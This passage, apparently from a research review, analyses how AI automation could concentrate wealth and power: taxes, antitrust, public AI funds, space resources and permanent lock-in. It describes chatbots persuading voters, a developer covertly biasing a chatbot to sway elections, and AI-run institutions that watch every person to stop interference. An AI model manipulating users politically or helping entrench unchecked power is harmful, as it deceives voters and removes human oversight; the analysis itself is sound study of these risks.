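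Democracies have done better still. Norway put its oil money into a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

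These cases suggest that a democracy would have a good chance of surviving a shift from wages to AI profits if it was strong before the shift began. But no government has yet been able to do without its people entirely. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and its police officers and soldiers are human.

Pensioners may be a closer comparison. Most no longer work, yet the American government spends over a third of its budget on pensions and health care for older people, who vote in large numbers. But they can demand this because elections work, and they earned many of those benefits while the economy still needed their labor.

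Acemoglu and Robinson's account also implies that people would keep some power after their work loses its value, since the British government in 1866 was frightened by the crowd in the streets. As Trammell and Patel noted, people can have power because of the damage they could do, though they would have much less power over a ruler whose police and army were machines.

### Output and power between countries

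A country's total output is a useful but rough guide to whether it will win a war. *The Power of Nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that total output overstates the strength of poor, populous countries, because they use most of it to feed, govern and protect their own people. China lost the First Opium War to Britain, even though its economy was several times the size of Britain's when the war began in 1839.

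Beckley proposed multiplying output by output per person. If Y is a country's output and N its population, its power is roughly

P = Y × (Y/N) = Y²/N

Beckley's measure of national power multiplies a country's output by its output per person. Over the last two centuries, it predicted the winners of wars and international disputes better than output alone or the standard index of national power, which combines military, industrial and population figures. By Beckley's measure, the United States has about nine times China's power at market exchange rates, though its output is only one and a half times as large. At purchasing-power parity, it produces a quarter less than China but still has over twice the power.

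No measure of resources explains every war. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents with tiny economies, partly because those opponents cared much more about the outcome. Beckley's formula might also fail under full automation. It uses output per person to estimate how much a country has left after supporting its people. If robots did all the work, people would appear in the formula only as a cost, and a government that wanted more power would have a reason to spend less on them, which is the incentive Drago and Laine fear.

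Control over one essential product can matter more for political power than total output. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country gains political power over its trading partners when they depend on it more than it depends on them. Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing the product altogether, since a higher price for a small component barely affects the cost of the finished good. Rare-earth magnets make up very little of a car's cost, but Ford can't build cars without them, and it had to close a factory in Chicago for a week when China restricted magnet exports in 2025.

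### How much of what people read comes from AI

AI now writes a large share of new online text. The marketing firm Graphite analysed 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025 and estimated that by late 2024, about half of new articles were mostly written by AI. The share then levelled off. Another firm, Ahrefs, checked 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% seemed to be entirely AI-written. Both firms used AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, especially when people have edited the text.

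Far fewer people see AI-written articles than you would expect from their number. Graphite found that AI wrote only about 14% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. If AI and people publish equal numbers of articles, an article by a person is about six times as likely to appear there. Someone who publishes a million AI articles could therefore have less influence than one popular newspaper.

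Chatbots reach people more directly, though mostly not as a source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 7% used chatbots for news each week, including 15% of those under 25. People use them much more for advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or health advice, made up 29% of conversations, and another 24% were searches for information.

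Much of this advice has nothing to do with politics, but it could build trust that carries over to political questions. A man who has relied on a chatbot for two years to manage his diabetes may well believe what it tells him about a health-care bill. The company behind the chatbot may also be lobbying on AI laws. If voters relied on its chatbot for political news, that would weaken one of the checks on Zingales's loop, since he counts on independent media to tell voters what companies are doing.

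### Whether AI changes people's minds

In controlled experiments, conversations with AI models changed people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. A model optimised for persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the arguments to each person added very little. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and figures, but those answers were also less accurate. Over a third of the effect of a conversation remained after a month.

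Changing how people feel about a candidate is harder. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In smaller experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of television advertisements, but a voter who moves from 10 to 14 will usually still vote the same way.

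The participants also agreed to talk to the chatbot. Most real voters would never start such a conversation, and those who did could leave at any time. Chen and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with AI, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. This would save a campaign money, but its opponents could save the same amount.

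A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience it could try to persuade. If 3% of the people who talk politics with a persuasive chatbot change their vote, a campaign that gets 5% of voters to try its own chatbot wins over 0.15% of all voters. A company whose chatbot already discusses politics with half of all voters could win over 1.5%, enough to decide many close elections.

The developer would have to avoid getting caught. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Users noticed almost at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. But if a developer made its chatbot slightly more favourable to one party, no single conversation would look suspicious, and outsiders would have to compare thousands of answers to find the bias.

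## Can taxes, antitrust and shared ownership offset faster growth?

Where elections still decide who governs, voters could use taxes, antitrust law or public ownership to stop a few owners from outgrowing everyone else. To succeed, a policy has to either lower the owners' growth rate relative to other people's or transfer enough assets from them each year to keep the gap from widening.

Suppose a few owners hold 80% of a country's wealth. Their wealth grows by 18% a year and everyone else's by 12%, because the owners save more. The government could take half of the owners' wealth once, or 3% of it every year, and divide what it takes among everyone else. The table shows the owners' share of wealth, assuming everyone else invests what they receive.

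| Year | No policy | One transfer of 50% | Yearly transfers of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 87% | 53% | 67% |
| 20 | 92% | 65% | 60% |
| 34 | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 43% |

The single transfer is far more drastic, but the owners' wealth still grows faster afterwards, so they regain their 80% share within 34 years. From about year 17, the owners' share is lower under the yearly transfers.

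Let s be the owners' share, Δ the gap between the two continuously compounded growth rates, and τ the fraction of their wealth that the owners hand over each year. Then

(ds/dt)/s = (1 − s)Δ − τ

and the share stops changing when s = 1 − τ/Δ. Here Δ is about 5.2%, so a 3% tax eventually holds the owners to a little over 40%.

If people spend the money instead of investing it, the tax alone has to offset the whole difference in growth rates, which takes about 5% of the owners' wealth every year. If the owners' wealth doubled every year and everyone else's grew by half, the tax would have to take 25% of the owners' wealth each year.

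### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality under full automation. They also expect such a tax to be easier to justify than it is today, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of their earnings.

But the tax would slow growth more than it does now, because the growth rate of a fully automated economy depends directly on how much the owners reinvest. In the earlier example, machines produce their own value in new machines every year. If a tax led the owners to reinvest 70% of output instead of 80%, the continuously compounded growth rate would fall from 70% a year to 60%. After ten years the economy would be about 37% (e^(−0.1 × 10)) of the size it would have reached without the tax.

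Albrecht objects that workers would bear the tax for as long as they still earned wages. Suppose savers insist on a 3% return after tax and the government takes half of what capital earns. They will keep saving only if capital earns 6% before tax, so they build fewer machines until returns rise that far. With fewer machines, workers earn less. Even a worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people could still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it.

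Albrecht's argument gives good reason to think that capital taxes could hurt workers during the transition. It gives weaker reason to think the taxes would fail to limit concentration, since an owner who spends instead of saving stops growing richer relative to everyone else. A tax on only the largest fortunes might also reduce the number of machines less than Albrecht expects, because less wealthy savers could buy some of them.

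A tax on consumption would not discourage saving. Trammell notes that in a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax would cause no inefficiency if the revenue were divided equally among everyone. But an owner who saved 95% of their income would pay very little tax, and their wealth would keep growing faster than everyone else's.

### Capital that can leave

A country that taxes capital may lose it to other countries, because owners can leave their existing machines in place and build new ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that if capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes a year.

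Automation would make moving easier in other ways. Factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, and if machines became obsolete quickly, owners would soon have to decide where to build new ones. Some might choose international waters or outer space, which lie outside any country's jurisdiction.

Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens' economies are small. A 2010 US law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they failed to report American customers, and Switzerland then gave up much of its banking secrecy. But a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

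A haven would probably take a while to outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with 0.5% of world output and doubled every year while everyone else grew by 50% a year, it would need about 18 years to produce more than half of the world's total, though foreign investment would shorten that. Larger countries might also use force against it before then. A government can tax its residents on what they own anywhere in the world, so they would have to move themselves as well as their money to avoid the tax. Trammell and Patel point out that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is.

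### Land, inheritance and spending

Land and minerals can't move abroad, and taxing them doesn't reduce the supply. But the government can't collect more than they earn, because nobody would want to own a field that brings in $100 a year under a yearly tax of $101. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income. If capital earned 20% a year and wages were negligible, 5% of income would equal about 1% of total wealth, less than half of what the 3% tax in the table raises in its first year. Resources might eventually earn almost all income, once robot factories and solar panels covered the planet, but Trammell and Patel think the resource share could stay low for a long time.

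Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people tend to care less about what they leave than about what they spend themselves. About half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned for. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child.

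A government can collect an inheritance tax only about once a generation. The table shows what share of a fortune the tax would have to take every 30 years to cancel the owners' faster growth, assuming the government didn't give the money to others to invest.

| Yearly growth of the owners and everyone else | Tax needed every 30 years |
|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | 44% |
| 18% and 12% | 79% |
| 100% and 50% | 99.98% |

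Longer lives would make the tax less frequent still, and companies and AI systems don't die.

Trammell and Patel consider requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth every year, much as American foundations must already spend at least 5% of their assets. At a 20% return, a foundation that spends only the minimum still grows by about 15% a year. It would have to spend 8% of its wealth each year to grow no faster than someone who saves 60% of their income. Owners could also get around such a rule by calling an investment "spending", for example when they pay for research. They might also spend the money on political campaigns, so a rule meant to limit their economic power could give them more political power.

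### Giving more people a share

If large investors earn more because only they can buy into the fastest-growing private firms, governments could let everyone invest in those firms. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savers' deposits more freely, and making it easier for firms to sell shares to the public or harder for them to stay private. They also mention Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few huge companies, or even one, that anyone could buy shares in and that governments would regulate like utilities.

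Wider access to investments could give small savers the same returns as large ones, but it wouldn't make them save as much as large savers do. It would also do little for the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest.

A public wealth fund would give everyone a stake in the companies it holds. The largest such plan for AI is a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax that would transfer 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies to the fund. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with yearly receipts of at least $200 million, and Newsday reports that it would also apply to any new AI company that grew to that size.

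Taking shares has a more lasting effect than taking the same amount in cash, because the public's shares would grow in value as fast as everyone else's. But Sanders also suggests paying out 5% of the fund each year, or more than $1,000 per American. If the public spent that money while other shareholders used an equal dividend to buy more shares, the public's half of the shares would shrink to a third in about 14 years.

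Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that a public fund could support people's incomes without discouraging investment and innovation the way a tax on AI companies would. This argument is convincing if the fund buys its shares at market prices. But Sanders' fund would get them through a tax, and founders who expected to lose half of their company once it reached $200 million in sales would have a strong reason to start it in another country. Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that founders would do so.

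Sanders compares his plan to the funds in Norway and Alaska. The blogger Cameron (2026) replies in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Oil, for instance, can't leave Alaska to avoid a tax. Sanders justifies his plan on the grounds that AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge, which gives the public a claim to the profits but doesn't make it harder for the companies to leave.

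### Would governments gain too much power?

A policy meant to spread power could hand it to whoever runs the government. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the bill would give officials major control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the public's votes. A president who controlled the commission would have half the votes in every large AI company, which might greatly help someone planning a coup.

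Sanders replies that fewer than a dozen "Big Tech oligarchs" make these decisions now, without any vote. His bill also requires the president to choose the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (The Nation, 2026) that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

The danger comes mainly from the voting rights attached to shares, so a government could avoid much of it by giving citizens the income from shares without the votes. Company founders would then keep control. Splitting the votes among several independent funds might be better than either arrangement, though a determined president could try to take over those funds too.

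Trammell and Patel go further and consider an economy in which the state owns all capital. This economy wouldn't need central planning, because AI managers could run competing businesses and respond to prices. But nobody outside the government would own anything that could fund an opposition.

### Antitrust

Breaking up a company reduces its share at once, but doesn't remove whatever made the largest company grow faster. If one of the new companies gets slightly ahead, the process can begin again. A break-up also leaves the owners as rich as before. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the new companies and grew richer as the shares rose in value.

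Antitrust authorities can affect growth more directly by blocking takeovers or making a leading company share its resources with competitors. In September 2025, a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. This sharing reduces the time competitors need to catch up, and if growth is fast, that time matters more than the leader's present size. But courts are slow compared with AI progress. The government filed the Google case in 2020, and AI models can double in ability several times in the five years it took to reach that order.

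Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls competition policy a critical tool, but describes how governments might give it up. Rivalry with other countries could lead them to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, so antitrust would be weakest in the countries most worried about falling behind. Those companies could then buy up businesses in energy and logistics, and security concerns could draw them into partnership with the state.

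### Bargaining over data

People who supply the information that AI learns from could also demand a share of the profits. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that they can't do this individually, because information costs almost nothing to copy. Competition therefore pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can use it on a large scale.

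Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand newspapers. The developer can easily do without any one of them, so no single newspaper can ask for much. If all thousand bargained together, the developer might agree to pay them a share of its revenue every year, and the payments would grow with the company. But businesses that set a price together may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to state clearly when such bargaining is legal.

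Developers already have enormous collections of old text, which weakens the newspapers' position. Bargaining would work better for information that developers need continually, such as today's news or new scientific measurements. It would work less well if AI systems learned mostly from their own experiments. High prices might also help the largest developers, because smaller ones couldn't afford them.

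### Proposals and laws by late 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) finds that AI contributes little to American tax revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A company that spends everything it earns on growth may owe nothing, which is a serious gap in a tax on profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, about a tenth of what large American technology companies are spending on AI this year. Removing those breaks would slow these companies' growth without requiring a new kind of tax.

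Several bills in Congress would tax AI to help workers. Representative Greg Casar announced one in August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a federal trust fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026), funded by taxes on AI and digital advertising (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Others in Congress have suggested taxing the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

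These plans could do a lot for people who lose their jobs, but most of the money would go to wages, training and benefits, and would be spent rather than saved. The plans would therefore limit concentration only if they slowed the companies' growth, and only by as much as they slowed it. A token tax would also be hard to set. If the price of AI keeps falling 13-fold a year, a fixed charge per token would soon cost more than the AI itself, while a percentage of the price would raise less and less from each token.

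A public stake in AI companies has support from both parties and from the industry. President Trump said in June that making Americans partners in these companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI developers, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At OpenAI's value of $850 billion, its contribution would be worth about $125 per American. It would also create a conflict of interest, because the government would have a financial interest in a company it has to regulate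 (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

None of these federal plans had become law by early December. In November, 52% of California voters rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which opponents had warned would drive billionaires out of the state. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, and only another public vote can undo that ban. Even if the wealth tax had passed, billionaires whose fortunes grew by 25% a year, roughly the rate UBS found worldwide, would have made the money back in about three months.

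Taxes on high incomes did much better. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate on income above the same level. These taxes collect money every year, unlike a one-time wealth tax. But someone whose shares rise by $10 billion usually has no taxable income from the gain until they sell, so the owners of the fastest-growing fortunes can largely avoid these taxes.

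## Would a lead become permanent?

Even if taxes and antitrust failed to stop one actor from outgrowing the rest, its lead might be temporary, as Britain's was in the 19th century. A large share is locked in only when it is practically impossible to reverse.

If a leader's chance of losing control each year is p and never changes, it survives for t years with probability (1 − p)^t.

| Yearly chance of losing control | Lasts a century | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
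|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A leader could therefore be very secure by historical standards and still be almost certain to lose its lead within a few thousand years. To keep it much longer, the leader would have to remove nearly everything that has ended leads in the past.

### How past leads ended

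Leading countries mostly lost their position because others copied or defeated them. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Other countries destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years, although Hitler had claimed it would last a thousand.

Families lost their position when heirs divided the money or spent it. If two heirs split a fortune every 30 years, it has to grow about 2.3% a year faster than total wealth for each heir to have as large a share of total wealth as the founder did.

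Rulers also died, though it is unclear how much this mattered. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future and estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power long before old age, and if death matters mainly in the few regimes that are otherwise secure.

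In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only four things have sharply reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that transform them, state collapse, and plagues. The two world wars destroyed factories, brought very high taxes and inflation, and cut off foreign investments, all of which hurt the rich most. Communist governments seized property. When a state collapsed, nearly everyone became poorer, but the rich had more to lose. Plagues left land and buildings intact but killed so many workers that wages rose and rents fell.

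Most wars and revolts did not reduce inequality. Scheidel finds mixed effects from the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War, and says civil wars in developing countries tend to increase inequality. Where inequality did fall, the effect faded as populations recovered after plagues and top tax rates fell in the decades after the world wars.

The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes the claim that only disasters make wealth more equal. A century ago the richest 1% owned between 50% and 70% of private wealth in Western countries, and their share fell sharply until the 1970s. In *Wealth and history*, he attributes much of this fall to ordinary people buying homes and saving for pensions, rather than to the rich losing what they had. According to the Independent Institute's review of his book, housing and funded pensions rose from about a quarter of all wealth in 1890 to nearly three quarters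 in 2010.

Sweden supports Waldenström's explanation, because it fought in neither world war and its wealth still became much more evenly distributed. Scheidel would answer that the wars and the fear of communism changed policy in neutral countries too. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the great growth in home ownership came just after the wars. But Waldenström's evidence shows that the rich can lose share of wealth for decades without anyone destroying their property.

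### What automation would take away

Both accounts depend heavily on the value of human work. In Waldenström's, people bought homes and pensions out of their wages. In Scheidel's, plagues helped the survivors because employers needed them. In a review of Scheidel's book, the sociologist Corey Payne (2019) argues that violence alone can't explain why some shocks reduced inequality and others did not. Payne thinks the value of work also mattered in the world wars, because governments that needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers had to offer them something in return, and those workers used their stronger position to win lasting rights and benefits.

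Under full automation, a plague would not raise wages, because machines would still do the work. A government could fight a world war without needing anything from its citizens. War could still destroy the property of the rich, and a revolutionary government could still seize it. But the survivors could no longer build wealth from their wages, so whoever kept or captured the remaining machines might soon be as dominant as the old owners.

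### Fortunes that heirs can't spend

Trammell and Patel expect inheritance to matter much more after automation. Today, young people save part of their wages for old age, and their savings pay for machines that raise the wages of the next generation. Without wages, children would have only what their parents gave them. If people also lived much longer, children might wait a very long time to inherit. If a parent had a child at 30 and lived to 130, the child would inherit at 100, unless the parent handed over some of the money earlier.

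Only taxes, confiscation and heirs who squandered the money would then limit family fortunes. Suppose 1,000 families start equally rich, and in each generation a third of the heirs spend everything. After five generations, about 130 families would still have their fortunes. If legal restrictions reduced that share to one in 20, about 770 would.

Families have restricted what heirs can do with inherited wealth for centuries. Under an entail, the owner of an estate could live on its income but had to leave the land to the next heir. A modern trust can similarly pay descendants an allowance without letting them withdraw the rest. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to invest more in ways to enforce such restrictions, which they call commitment technology. AI might make these much more effective, because a human trustee may give in to an heir's requests, while an AI could keep refusing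 them in every later generation.

The history of entails also shows the method's weakness. Trusts could protect a fortune from heirs much better than from governments, because lawmakers could abolish such arrangements, as most Western countries did with entails one or two centuries ago.

Even without trusts, wasteful heirs would not make wealth more equal. The 130 families who kept their fortunes would own a larger share of total wealth if they had bought what the others sold. Squandering makes it harder for any particular family to remain among the richest, but after automation it would no longer give people without capital a chance to become wealthy.

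### Institutions run by AI

A government that controlled its own laws would not have the trusts' problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The institution would have to preserve the goals, keep acting on them, and stop anyone from interfering.

Preserving the goals is the easiest part. An AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the people who wrote a constitution could judge new cases much as they would have, including those the text doesn't cover because they never considered them. Computers can also protect stored information by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. These odds hold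 only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

Acting on the goals is harder, because an AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might change what it wants. The institution could restart an original copy whenever it faced an important decision, or ask many copies with different experiences to vote. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of the goal that every copy shares. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is the least certain part of their argument. A very cautious institution might avoid the problem by forbidding new philosophy or even new technology.

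To stop interference, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, on a fairly low estimate of what a brain can do. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than five times today's world output. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would fall below 1% of today's output by about 2040. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or leave for space without permission.

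All this assumes that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, and that the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. The argument therefore explains how a winner could stay in charge, but gives no reason to expect that anyone will win. Finnveden and colleagues say only that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely.

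People might still want permanent institutions. If AI made wars and inventions come much faster, rulers might need far more stability than today's governments have just to stay in power for life. They could begin with arrangements meant to last a few decades and strengthen them over time. Permanent institutions would not require permanent rulers, because the same methods could protect a constitution that let people change everything except their right to vote.

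### The ceiling on technology

If growth has a ceiling, a leader loses its advantage once followers reach that ceiling too. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expects technology to have such a ceiling.

Suppose a country controls a fraction r of the world's land, energy and materials, and its technology gets m times as much output from each unit as everyone else's does. Its share of world output is then

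mr / (mr + 1 − r)

A country with a quarter of the world's resources and technology 27 times as productive as everyone else's produces 90% of world output. Once everyone else has equally good technology, its share falls to a quarter.

Davidson thinks the leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so 1% of the sun's energy would be more than ten million times what the planet receives. If the country with 90% of output also claimed 90% of the solar system, r would rise to about 0.9, and its share of output would stay at about 90% after the others caught up in technology. Its lead in resources would be permanent, and it might have gained it without attacking anyone.

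*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to Russia's expansion. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and the Russian state is still powerful largely because of that land. But Russia has about 11% of the world's land and produces only about 2% of the world's output. Land is a poor guide to wealth today because countries differ so much in people, skills and institutions. It would be a much better guide if every country had the same machines and nobody needed workers.

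### Could the first to arrive take more than its share?

If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, expanding into space would preserve a lead but not increase it. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim 90% or more of space.

Industry in space that builds more of itself would give the first arrival a large advantage. If a leader's factories doubled every year, it would have 32 times its original equipment after five years. A rival that then arrived with as much equipment as the leader had started with, and grew at the same rate, would get only about 3% of what the two eventually claimed. The leader could also build its equipment in space, while the rival would still have to launch everything from Earth. According to Forethought's podcast, useful orbits are also scarce, and the first arrival would have had more chances to learn from its mistakes.

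A rival with a large economy on Earth could make up for some of this by launching more equipment. It would also have a strong reason to act before the leader's five years were up.

The first to launch a probe to another star might not be the first to arrive, because a rival could later launch a faster one. Suppose a leader sends a probe at half the speed of light to a star 100 light-years away, which takes 200 years. A rival's probe that launches 50 years later at 99% of the speed of light arrives 49 years before the leader's. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason to doubt that the first to leave would win. The doubt would mostly disappear once probes travelled at close to the speed of light, because nobody could build a much faster one.

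The first arrival would also have to keep what it took. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a star system would be easy to defend, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances at speeds where a cloud of dust could destroy their ships. By contrast, *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours whoever attacks first. Kleitz is writing about states that can already reach each other's spacecraft, so the argument is more relevant to the solar system than to distant stars. If Kleitz is right, a country with 90% of the solar system's industry might have a great deal to lose in a surprise attack.

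### What space law says

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The treaty is much less clear about extracted materials. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Under this interpretation, a company can't own an asteroid but can mine all of it and own the material. The treaty doesn't mention sunlight. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for countries to share the benefits of space resources, but none of the three largest space powers joined it.

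No court could make a dominant country obey these rules, and any member can leave the 1967 treaty on a year's notice. Clearer law might still help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to stop a land grab in space, while they still could, if it plainly broke international law.

Rivals could also agree on how to divide future resources before anyone knows who will be ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers a deal in which the United States and China each get a fixed share, with automated systems to monitor and enforce it. Each would give up its chance of taking everything to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Such a deal would itself be a form of lock-in, and countries left out of the negotiations might get very little.

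### Why control might still fail

On his blog Cold Takes, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the distant future, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later made the argument in much more detail, but three difficulties remain.

Several people or governments would probably have to cooperate to gain that much power, and they could split over which goals to make permanent. Distance would make later splits harder to prevent. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light-years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a colony there to answer an order. Finnveden and colleagues think this delay wouldn't matter if every colony's AI had exactly the same goals and the same rules for settling disagreements. It would matter a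 great deal if people ran the colonies, or if the AI systems changed even slightly.

Rulers also make mistakes. Hitler's decision to invade the Soviet Union in 1941 was fatal because the Soviet Union could fight back. A ruler with no rivals and no need for workers could make terrible decisions for centuries and stay in power, so mistakes are less likely to bring down a world government than the government of one country among many.

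New technology has often upset old powers, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. A government without competitors might prevent this. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, and changed its policy only after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign fleet, but it couldn't ban an invention it hadn't thought of. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about hacking. If one government ran every army and power station with copies of the same AI, any flaw a hacker found in one copy would exist in all of them.
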